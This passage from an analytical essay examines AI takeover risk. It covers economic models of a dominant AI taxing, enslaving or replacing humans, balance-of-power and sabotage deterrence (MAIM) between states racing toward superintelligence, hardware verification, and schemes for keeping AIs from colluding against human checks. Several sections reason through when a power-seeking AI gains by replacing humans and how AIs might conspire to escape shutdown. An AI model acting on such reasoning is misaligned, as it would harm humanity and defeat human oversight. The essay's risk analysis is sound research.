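Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal to build AIs that care only about the near future, which some safety researchers think would give them less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In his model, a short-sighted AI takes everything. That is a fair warning about an AI that already rules, but short-sighted goals are meant to stop an AI from trying to become the ruler, so the proposal could still reduce the overall danger.

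### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take anything from humans, perhaps because many AIs have an uncertain hold on the same people. It has no future taxes to protect, so if humans have built up a large stock of zinc, it steals it. Humans therefore produce only what they need to live on, and offer to produce more if the AI pays first.

Let *E* be what a completed trade is worth to the AI, and *I* what it gains by ignoring humans and doing something else. Because the AI pays now and receives the zinc later, it accepts the offer if

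*d* ≥ *I*/*E*,

where *d* now covers only the wait for delivery. If the trade is worth 40 and ignoring humans is worth 20, a factor of 0.5 is enough. If the AI finds something better to do, worth 36, it needs a factor of 0.9. Thompson assumes that humans will deliver, since the AI would otherwise take what little they have. That leaves out the effort of producing the zinc. If the work cost humans more than the AI could take from them, they would do better to keep the payment and not work, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay.

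In Thompson's payoffs, humans receive a full price for their zinc here and nothing for it under a permanent ruler, although he describes them as worse off at each step. The payoffs differ because humans can refuse to produce here, whereas Thompson gives them no choices in the permanent-ruler case.

Thompson takes the idea of credit from Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which uses the reports of about 20 Europeans who travelled in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave quickly with whatever they stole, while the villagers seldom travelled and often had no defences. The villagers protected themselves by keeping few goods in stock. They asked for cloth, alcohol and tobacco in advance, used them up before anyone could take them back,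 and made the traders wait months or years for delivery. A trader who was owed ivory also had a reason to protect the villagers who owed it.

Some villages held their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they couldn't leave unharvested in the forest. Leeson thinks the tribute they demanded from visiting traders worked like an insurance premium. If one caravan in five came to plunder and caused a loss of 40, a tribute of 10 from each of the four peaceful ones would cover it.

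Trade survived the threat of theft. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied legal exports worth close to $4 million a year through Angola alone. Credit to producers rarely appears in records from the first half of the century but is common in the second, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves. This fits Leeson's explanation, because credit works best for goods that nobody has gathered yet. But traders may have paid in advance simply because hunters and gatherers needed supplies while they worked, so the timing doesn't prove that credit was a defence against robbery.

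Competition also seems to have mattered. Some villages had so much contact with the coast that they were tired of cloth and asked higher prices than one traveller could afford. Leeson expects that a caravan without competitors would have left villagers with little more than subsistence. Like that caravan, an AI without rivals would not have to outbid anyone.

Credit's greatest weakness is that it protects goods but not the people who make them. It gave villagers little protection against traders who wanted slaves. Thompson's AI can steal, trade or leave, but it can't force anyone to work. From the 1890s, agents of the Congo Free State, King Leopold II's private colony, forced people to work by holding women hostage until the men of the village brought in enough wild rubber. The villagers could not bargain by leaving the rubber ungathered once someone could punish them for refusing.

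### When the land is worth more than the people

Unless humans can punish theft, Thompson's case for restraint depends on humans making something that the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. He defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage and the value of an AI's computing power, much as Smith does. But the gain from trade can still be worth less than the land and energy that humans use. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would gain little by enslaving humans, because robots would be cheaper, better and more reliable.

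The Mongols could have chosen pasture, but Thompson gives his AI no such alternative. Suppose the AI can also clear humans away and use their land and energy for itself. This costs it *C* in the first year, after subtracting whatever it seizes, and brings in *R* in every later year. Replacing humans is then worth −*C* + *dR*/(1 − *d*), which is more than taxing them when

*d* > (*T* + *C*)/(*R* + *C*).

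The right-hand side is below 1 only if *R* is greater than *T*. A sufficiently patient AI therefore replaces humans if their replacements would bring in more, but the AI never gains by replacing them if humans bring in at least as much. The table keeps the earlier values for seizure and taxation and sets *R* at 40 and *C* at 200.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax every year | Replace humans | Best for the AI |
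|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 123 | 100 | −107 | Take everything |
| 0.90 | 190 | 300 | 160 | Tax |
| 0.97 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,093 | Replace |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 3,000 | 3,760 | Replace |

Taxing humans is the AI's best choice only if its discount factor is between about 0.78 and 0.96. Below that range, the AI is too impatient to wait for future taxes. Above it, the AI is patient enough to invest in getting rid of the taxpayers. If the cost of replacement falls from 200 to 50, the upper limit falls to 0.89. If replacement costs nothing, taxation is never the best choice. The long time horizon that Thompson counts on to protect humans would therefore make them less safe once machines could use the land more profitably than they do.

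A rough calculation suggests that *R* could plausibly exceed *T*. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar farms averaging 5 watts per square metre would produce 10 kilowatts on that land, more than 80 times the energy in a person's food. At 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth $12 to $24 a day, before the cost of the panels. World output is roughly $40 per person per day, so a tax of one half would bring in about $20, and much of that output already comes from machines. Cheaper solar panels would favour replacement, as would robots that reduced the value of human work. An AI that had plenty of energy but too few chips would have less use for the land.

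Maxwell Tabarrok, who thinks human work will keep its value, notes in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that the decline of horses is a common objection to this view. The objection is even more damaging to Thompson's argument. Farmers owned their horses, fed them and received everything they produced, so they had the same kind of interest in them as Olson's rancher has in his cattle. Farmers still stopped breeding most of their horses once tractors were more profitable. An AI could similarly let the human population shrink without killing anyone, by leaving people too poor to raise children.

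Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to cause less harm, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But however hard they try, they may have nothing to offer, because he has assumed that the AI doesn't rely on anything humans produce. Humans might still own something it would accept, such as land it could use, but an AI that strong could take the land.

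### The life on offer

Even where Thompson's reasoning holds, few people would choose most of the outcomes he calls favourable. He describes taxation by the AI as a kind of theft, because humans get nothing in return. If the AI enslaved humans, he writes, it would be "a rational slave-owner rather than a rational autocrat" and would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output. He thinks its self-interest would at least protect people from pointless cruelty.

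The history of slavery suggests that this protection depends on how much it costs to replace a worker. In eighteenth-century Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, planters worked enslaved people so hard that deaths outnumbered births, and they bought more people from Africa to make up the difference. They had a strong interest in their plantations' output, but much less in whether any particular person survived.

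Thompson also treats humanity as a single producer, which hides the people who produce nothing. An AI that kept humans for their output would have a reason to feed a skilled miner, and perhaps the miner's children. It would have no such reason to support someone too old or too ill to work, unless neglecting them made the others work less. The fear of spreading theft, if it worked, would protect pensioners who owned property, but an AI's interest in future output would not. That interest also wouldn't give anyone a say in how the AI ruled, so the humans it kept would lack much of what human security means.

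### An AI that cannot control its helpers

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018, published in a journal in 2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, gives a reason for restraint that would apply even if humans were useless to the AI. Gans argues that an AI would face the same problem with its own helpers that humans face with AI. In his "jungle" model, anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, and a paperclip AI starts out with no power over others. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. Such a helper would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and could take all its resources, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does switch on research AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because they could not take its resources, and it gets its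 materials through trade.

The result depends on the AI being almost certain that a powerful helper would betray it. If the AI has 10 units of resources and a loyal helper could win it 1,000, it gains on average by switching the helper on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. An AI that expected humans to shut it down soon would have even less to lose. Gans argues that giving the helper the goal of handing over what it seizes would not remove the risk, because the helper could never be sure it had finished the job and might go on gathering power at its maker's expense. He concedes that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate helper and still keep its original goals. Thompson assumes that his AI is strong enough to control any helpers, so Gans's argument offers humans no extra protection in Thompson's model.

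In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), Peter Salib extends the worry to an AI that improves itself directly. He points out that the improved version might have different goals and would then want to keep them. An AI that understood this would avoid improving itself unless it had solved the problem of giving a stronger system the right goals. Salib allows that some AIs might solve that problem and that others might fail to notice the danger.

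An AI's reluctance to improve itself may not matter much if people make that decision for it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier* argues that developers will have AIs improve themselves as soon as they can, and have already begun to. The same commenter expects an AI to become able to take over the world before it can build a stronger AI that shares its goals, in which case it could attack without improving itself. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans thinks the greater risk is that a human will deliberately create an AI to acquire power, and that the AI will succeed.

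## Balance of power and deterrence between states with advanced AI

A person who builds an AI to gain power may well be the leader of a government. Other governments would have strong reasons to resist, and could use their armies, spies and nuclear weapons to do so. According to balance-of-power theory, states that fear domination join forces against the state closest to achieving it, so no state dominates the rest.

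Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units of strength, and the stronger side wins any war. If the strongest state attacks, the other two would together have 60 units against its 40. The state with 35 would face 65, and the state with 25 would face 75. No state can safely try to conquer another as long as the third comes to the victim's aid. The third has a selfish reason to help, because if the strongest state absorbed the one with 35, it would have 75 units and could then easily conquer the state with 25.

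The balance fails once one state has more than half of the total strength. Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units. If the strongest grows by 20 per cent a year while the others stand still, it overtakes their combined 60 units in a little over two years. At 50 per cent a year, it draws level in one year. The balance also fails if help arrives too late. If the strongest state defeats the one with 35 units before the third can mobilise, loses 10 units in the fighting and can use only half of what it captures, it still ends up with 47.5 units against 25.

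AI could also undermine the assumption in balance-of-power theory that allies can add their strength together. Two armies can fight side by side, but two second-rate AI programmes don't add up to a first-rate one. If the leader's AI can break into both allies' military networks, having two networks doesn't protect them. The allies could pool their chips and researchers, but that would take time and a good deal of trust.

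A country's share of the world's computing power is a poor measure of whether it could overrule other countries. By Segal's figures, the United States had about three quarters of the total, but Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and nuclear weapons allow a weaker state to do terrible damage to a stronger one.

### How often balances have held

Most of the evidence for balance of power theory comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines cases outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the group's eight case studies, which include Assyria, Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China and the Americas before and after Columbus. In these cases the usual outcome was hegemony, meaning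 that one state effectively controlled the foreign policy of the others. The group chose the cases because earlier research had neglected them, so we can't use them to estimate how often balances fail in general, but they do refute the claim that balances always form.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why states fail to combine against a would-be hegemon. Resistance benefits every threatened state, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Some states join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. States may also be unsure who the real threat is, and those that unite against an old hegemon can help a new one rise. An ambitious state can encourage these failures with bribes and separate deals. In China, Qin broke up one alliance after another and conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE.

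Balances of power last longer when weaker states can copy the leader's innovations, and AI developers have so far copied one another within months. Balances are more fragile when each conquest makes the next one easier. An AI lead would have the same effect if better AI let the leader build still better AI faster than rivals could copy it. Europe's balance survived partly because Russia and the United States entered from outside. No comparable outsider remains, because every large country already belongs to the same system.

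Balance-of-power theory still has defenders. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, argues that the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. This is compatible with the historical record, because states can try to balance and fail. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes that strong versions of the theory can't survive the evidence. A weak version might, but it would have to separate the pressures on states from predictions about the outcome. For states with advanced AI, that means others will probably resist a bid for dominance but can't be counted on to succeed.

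### Why states fight when both would lose by it

Even where a balance of power exists, it doesn't explain why wars happen. There is usually a bargain that would leave both sides better off than fighting, as with the land that settlers and a tribe both claimed. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach it. They may hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, or they may face a commitment problem, in which the sides can't credibly promise to keep the bargain.

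Hidden information can lead to war. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 40 or 70 per cent. A weak A would settle for 32, and a strong one would insist on 56. If B offers 56, it keeps 44 for certain. If it offers 32, it keeps 68 when A is weak, but a strong A would fight, leaving B with an expected 24. The low offer is better for B on average if it puts the chance that A is strong below about 55 per cent. If B puts that chance at 30 per cent, it will therefore make the low offer and accept a 30 per cent risk of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would say the same.

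AI makes it harder for a state to tell when a rival is bluffing about its capabilities, because demonstrating a capability can make it useless. A government that demonstrated how its AI breaks into military networks, for example, would show its rival which vulnerabilities to fix.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information leaves too much about war unexplained. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, then went to war because it had learned enough about him to be fairly sure that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Better information about a rival's AI programme could similarly give a government a reason to attack.

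### When an expected loss of power makes war pay

Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A declining state may prefer to fight while it can still win, because the rising state can't commit to being generous later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and describes this commitment problem as a greater danger than hidden information.

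A simple version of the model shows how fast a shift has to be. Two states share a benefit of 1 each year. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, and the winner would take the whole benefit from then on. War would cost the declining state *c* a year. With a discount factor of *d*, fighting now is worth

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

to it. If it waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ. The rising state makes the offers, and from next year it will offer only just enough to prevent a war. The most it can do to keep the peace now is to give up its entire share this year. Peace is therefore worth at most

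1 + *d*(*p* − Δ − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

Fighting is worth more than this when

*d*Δ > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*).

If *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.1, war is worth 6 to the declining state. Peace is worth at most 6.4 minus 9 times Δ, so a fall of slightly less than 4.5 percentage points is enough to make war the better choice. If the state expects a fall of 10 points, peace is worth at most 5.5.

Both states could avoid the war if promises were binding. A permanent 70% share of the benefit would be worth 7 to the declining state and leave 3 for the rising state, compared with 6 and 2 from fighting. But the declining state knows that once the rising state was stronger, it would do better to cut the payments.

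| Declining state's chance of winning today | Yearly cost of war to it | Fall in one year that makes war pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 6.7 points |
| 70% | 0.10 | 4.4 points |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2.2 points |
| 70% | 0.01 | 3.4 points |
| 70% | 0.30 | 6.7 points |
| 70% | 0.60 or more | no fall is enough |

The last row assumes that the worst a declining state can suffer in peacetime is to receive nothing. A nuclear war would be so destructive that it belongs in that row, unless leaders expected their rival to destroy them anyway. Attacks that risk smaller losses for the attacker are more tempting, which suggests that a government worried about another's AI would turn to sabotage long before it considered invasion.

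The speed of the shift matters more than its size. In the main example, a fall of 20 points in one year leads to war. If the same fall takes five years, at 4 points a year, peace is possible, but the rising state would have to give up 96 per cent of the benefit in the first year and 80 per cent in the fifth. Few governments could persuade their citizens to accept that, so real wars might start at smaller shifts than the model suggests. Negotiating more often wouldn't help, because if the two states met every month and discounted the future at the same yearly rate, a fall of about 0.35 points a month would be enough to cause war.

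In the past, power seldom shifted this fast without a war, because a rising state had to build factories and train soldiers. AI could shift it much faster if a small lead in research allowed one country to develop new weapons years ahead of everyone else. Powell also applies the reasoning to disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are also a source of power, so a country that sells them to a rival may face a stronger rival in the next negotiation, and a country that can't buy them may expect to grow weaker if it waits.

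The model doesn't explain every war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that, under the model, rising states have good reason to keep the peace while they grow stronger, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War when they were weak and rising. The model also treats each state as a single calculating actor. Its figures are best read as a sign of how small a change might lead to war, rather than as forecasts.

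### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Under MAIM, each major power watches the others' AI projects. The clearest warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. A state that saw one under way in a rival country would try to disrupt it. It might start by covertly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centres or attack targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this has less reason to bid for dominance, because rivals would probably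 wreck the project before it was finished.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such threats are credible for now. Data centres for the most advanced AI cost billions of dollars, and their size and heat make them hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a few vulnerable producers. The essay appeared in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds.

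Despite its similar name, the arrangement works quite differently from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | An attack that has already begun | A project that seems close to giving its owner dominance |
| The response | Retaliation against the attacker's country | Sabotage of the project, with wider attacks in reserve |
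| What the threat must achieve | Damage that no government would accept | Failure of the project, or a long delay |
| What must remain vulnerable | Cities | Data centres, their networks and their supplies |
| How easily others see the trigger | Large missile launches are conspicuous | Research inside a data centre is easy to hide |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

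Hendrycks and Khoja object to critics who judge MAIM by nuclear standards, and compare it instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme through pre-emptive attacks. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage can still do damage, but it doesn't send the intended warning. If a covert attack looks like a software fault, the victim has no reason to think it has crossed anyone's red line.

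Critics doubt that a government could detect what it is supposed to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates this difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can't reliably predict how capable their own next model will be. Its abilities may also grow after training, when people connect it to better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this through spies. Suppose its spies detect nine out of ten real recursions but also wrongly report one in ten ordinary projects. If one project in 20 is a real recursion, a government that acts on every alarm will sabotage ordinary projects about two thirds of the time.

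MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspectors to tell it when to carry out the threat. A state could threaten other targets to get inspectors in, but that would be blackmail on a scale that governments have good reason to resist.

The red line is also hard to place. By the time AIs are doing all the research, there may be little time left to react. Before then, a developer can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, and the point at which humans stop mattering to it may pass unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals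 have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. But the collapse of a power grid is a single unmistakable event, while automation increases gradually and gives a government many chances to convince itself that its rival will tolerate a little more.

Sabotage may not do enough damage either. MIRI points out that developers can return to the last undamaged copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that the essay describes, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. In a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research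 organisation, argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about as bad as having a rival sabotage it.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10. If sabotage either ends the project for good or fails completely, the government will go ahead whenever it thinks sabotage has more than a 10 per cent chance of failing. If sabotage only delays success by a year, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the value of dominance to 90, still far more than the cost. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, conclude that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, but expects it to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently.

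Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop superintelligence to be useful. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions. The model of preventive war supports this reply more than critics allow, because spreading a shift in power over five years instead of one can prevent a war. A delay could therefore be valuable even if both countries eventually built the same systems. But it would have to slow the leader at least as much as the follower, or it could change who was ahead.

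Escalation is a more serious problem. If sabotage does too little, governments may threaten missile strikes, and a strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an open attack on a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Under the MAIM proposal, states would therefore avoid protecting their projects too heavily and would build data centres far from cities. But the same weaknesses that let a foreign government disrupt a dangerous project could also let criminals steal the model.

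Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Spies will watch foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone has a doctrine for it. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models. They are persuasive on this point, but it is less clear that an agreed ladder of attacks would make governments more cautious, since it might also make the milder attacks seem acceptable.

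MIRI would move the line to activities that are easier to detect, such as manufacturing advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. This would also leave more time to respond to violations. But it would prevent much AI development that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to allow, and countries would lose some of its benefits.

### What could reassure a rival

Deterrence works by making a bid for dominance less likely to succeed. A government could also try to show that it wouldn't abuse dominance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that anything could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But no government is likely to be that certain, and a modest change in its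 beliefs might be enough.

The declining state described earlier fights if it expects to lose more than 4.4 points. If an American AI advantage could cost it 40 points, and it sees a 50 per cent chance each that such an advantage is possible, that America would get it first, and that America would exploit it, then its expected loss is 5 points and it attacks. If America can reduce the chance of exploitation, as the state sees it, to 40 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4 points. War is then avoidable, provided America also offers very generous terms in the meantime.

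Public promises would probably be less credible than usual. Patell and Guest explain that a promise is credible if breaking it would do the promiser more harm than good, and few ordinary penalties could outweigh world dominance. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Other countries could punish a breach only if they still had the power to do so. Even a sincere promise might not last, because a new government could take over or the prospect of dominance could change the current government's intentions.

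One proposed option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. A model that refused to plan the subjugation of another country would at least slow a leader who ordered it to do so. But a government that could train such a model could also train a different one, and its rivals might have no way to find out which one its armed forces were using. This is less of a problem if the limit is built into hardware that the government can't secretly change.

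*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would contain a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block uses that an agreement prohibited. Because rivals would fear hidden flaws in one another's designs, they could design the system together, or fit two such processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock itself whenever the two processors' outputs differed. A tamper-resistant case would protect the parts, and an international body would monitor the factories and test a random sample of the finished chips.

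Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who tested one chip in every thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. With 10,000 doctored chips, the chance would be above 99.99 per cent. But a spy who wanted to steal a copy of a powerful model might need only one doctored chip, and the tests would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing large secret training runs than at preventing theft.

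*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, reaches a similar conclusion about inspection. It considers an agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing power. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let rivals check that they had complied. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, but a few can run it once it exists. States can't easily prove that they have deleted every copy, since the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. An agreement would therefore be much easier to enforce before anyone had trained a dangerous model than afterwards.

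Progress in training methods also makes limits on computing power less useful every year. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 processors today would need about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more places. Smuggled chips and military data centres would be the hardest to check, and rivals would probably most want to inspect the military ones.

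Inspection can remove a reason for war by showing that a rival's project is harmless, but it can also show that the rival is about to pull ahead. The declining state may then decide to attack at once, as Powell's account of Britain would suggest. Inspection therefore needs to come with limits on how quickly the balance of power can change. Governments have accepted such limits before. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable, even when this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

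Companies complicate all these proposals, because a government may not control what its companies build, and rival states may not believe that it lacks control. According to a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. An American chief executive who boasts of a coming lead in AI can alarm a foreign government even if Washington has no plan to exploit that lead.

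### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with communication and broad principles. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

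The most specific commitment is also the least documented. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A government that broke it could deny ever making it, so it is a weak signal even by the standards of public promises.

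The incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an AI agent attacked foreign computers without orders, its government could say so before the victim treated the attack as sabotage. The victim would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and a record of honest reports about smaller incidents would help. But these accounts describe no measure that would slow either country's AI development or let either inspect the other's data centres, so the expected shift in power, which drives preventive war in Powell's model, is as large as it was before the talks.

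### Whom a balance between states protects

A balance of power can protect the strongest states while harming everyone else, as when the two AIs in the earlier example kept the peace while dividing the humans' land. In the three-state example, the state with 40 units could take 10 from the weakest and the one with 35 could take 15. Each would then have 50, and neither could overpower the other. Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar to Poland between 1772 and 1795, dividing it in stages until nothing was left. They watched one another's gains closely, and the balance between them survived.

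Deterrence between states also does not limit how each government treats its own population. During the Cold War, Soviet nuclear weapons helped protect Soviet citizens from an American attack but not from the Soviet police.

As long as humans command the states, MAIM could also offer them some protection against misaligned AI. A government that can disable a rival's data centres might also be able to stop an AI that had escaped the rival's control. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a recursion in one country would alarm even its allies, because the AIs might end up under nobody's control. Every government able to stop such an AI would then have a reason to watch for it and act against it.

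That protection disappears if AIs take command of the states. Two AI rulers might deter each other effectively by threatening each other's data centres, since each would need its own to survive, and neither would have to promise anything to the humans living around them. Governments could also give up command gradually without meaning to. If a recursion might give a rival dominance within weeks, officials will want AI to watch for warning signs and perhaps to launch the first cyberattack, even though AI models have escalated readily in some simulated crises.

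## Whether several AIs would stay separate and check one another

A misaligned AI would have to contend with governments that use AI and with other companies' AIs, and it might be no stronger than any of those AIs. Much of the hope for a multipolar world depends on this, because humans who are too slow to check a powerful AI themselves could rely on other AIs to do it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects good AIs to police bad ones. He says that if an AI got out of control, people could build another solely to disable it. He thinks the second AI would win if both had the same computing power, because a specialised system beats a general one at its speciality.

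The advantage over a rogue AI could be much larger than LeCun's argument requires. If a rogue held 1 per cent of the world's chips, others would hold 99 times as many. But those chips would help only if their owners noticed the rogue in time and agreed to stop it. AIs policing the others would also need a reason to act. An AI that owns data centres has its own reasons to want thieves stopped, even if it doesn't care about humans. But if AIs wanted a property rule that covered only AIs, they would have little reason to step in when the victim was human.

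### Getting honest answers from AIs that nobody trusts

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants to use superintelligent systems to answer questions, including questions about AI safety, without having to trust any one of them. The usual objection is that AIs meant to check one another would collude instead. Drexler thinks engineers can prevent this.

Suppose someone wants a design for a secure computer network. Several AIs with different training each propose one. Other AIs, trained with a reward for every real flaw they find, look for flaws in the proposals. A proposer that hides a back door in its design depends on every critic either missing it or keeping quiet, and it has no way to arrange this with them. Drexler lists the conditions that make such a conspiracy easier or harder.

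| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of AIs that must take part** | it is small | it is large |
| **Effect of one defector** | the plot survives | the plot fails |
| **Training, goals and roles** | they are similar | they differ, and some are opposed |
| **Communication** | any AI can reach any other | information flows through a few chosen channels |
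| **Decisions** | they repeat, and others can see them | each is a single move, with no memory of earlier ones |
| **Knowledge of the situation** | all the AIs share it | each knows only what its task requires |

Engineers would want several of these conditions anyway. A model that starts fresh on each problem gives more consistent results, and a company that wants good designs will ask for competing proposals. Engineers can also rerun a system from a saved copy and vary the question, which makes lying risky because the system can't predict which answer they will check.

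The benefit of having several critics depends on how different they are. If each has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a back door in a design and they fail independently, at least one of three critics will catch it 99.2 per cent of the time. Three identical copies that read the design in the same way will catch it only 80 per cent of the time.

Having more AIs can also weaken the incentive to conspire. Suppose a plot would give its members 100 to share equally, but would fail if any of them informed on it. Each AI thinks every other AI is 95 per cent likely to keep quiet. With two AIs, joining the plot is worth 0.95 × 50, or 47.5, to each. With twenty, the chance that all nineteen others keep quiet is only about 38 per cent and each share is 5, so joining is worth about 1.9. A small reward would then be enough to make informing more attractive than joining.

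That reasoning fails if the plot needs only a few of the AIs. Suppose five are enough and each has a 30 per cent chance of joining. In a group of five, all will join about 0.2 per cent of the time. In a group of twenty, at least five will join about 76 per cent of the time. Similarly, dictators have purged their inner circles because a plotter can more easily find enough allies in a larger one. Drexler's scheme therefore works only if one honest critic is enough to stop a bad proposal.

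Yudkowsky doubts that any scheme for keeping AIs separate and checking one another would hold if the AIs were much cleverer than its designers. If twenty such AIs would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to expect humans to prevent it. Even two AIs with completely different goals might both prefer getting rid of the humans who could switch them off, then tossing a coin for control of everything, to staying under human control. Each AI could predict what the other was likely to do much better than humans could, so humans would be poor partners in any such bargain.

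Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and an example of one that fails doesn't refute this. His logic is right, but such a narrow claim limits what his argument can support. Companies earn money from agents that remember earlier work, talk to one another and use the internet, which removes several of his conditions. Most leading models also learn from much of the same text. Drexler's systems answer questions under close supervision, whereas LeCun's police would act in the open world. Even if a developer followed Drexler's advice perfectly, other AI owners could ignore it.

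### If one actor pulls ahead

AIs can check each other only while they have comparable power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how a leader might end that situation by force. They assume that the first sufficiently powerful AI will try to disable all potential rivals as soon as it can, and that the next one will try to build a defence. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time,

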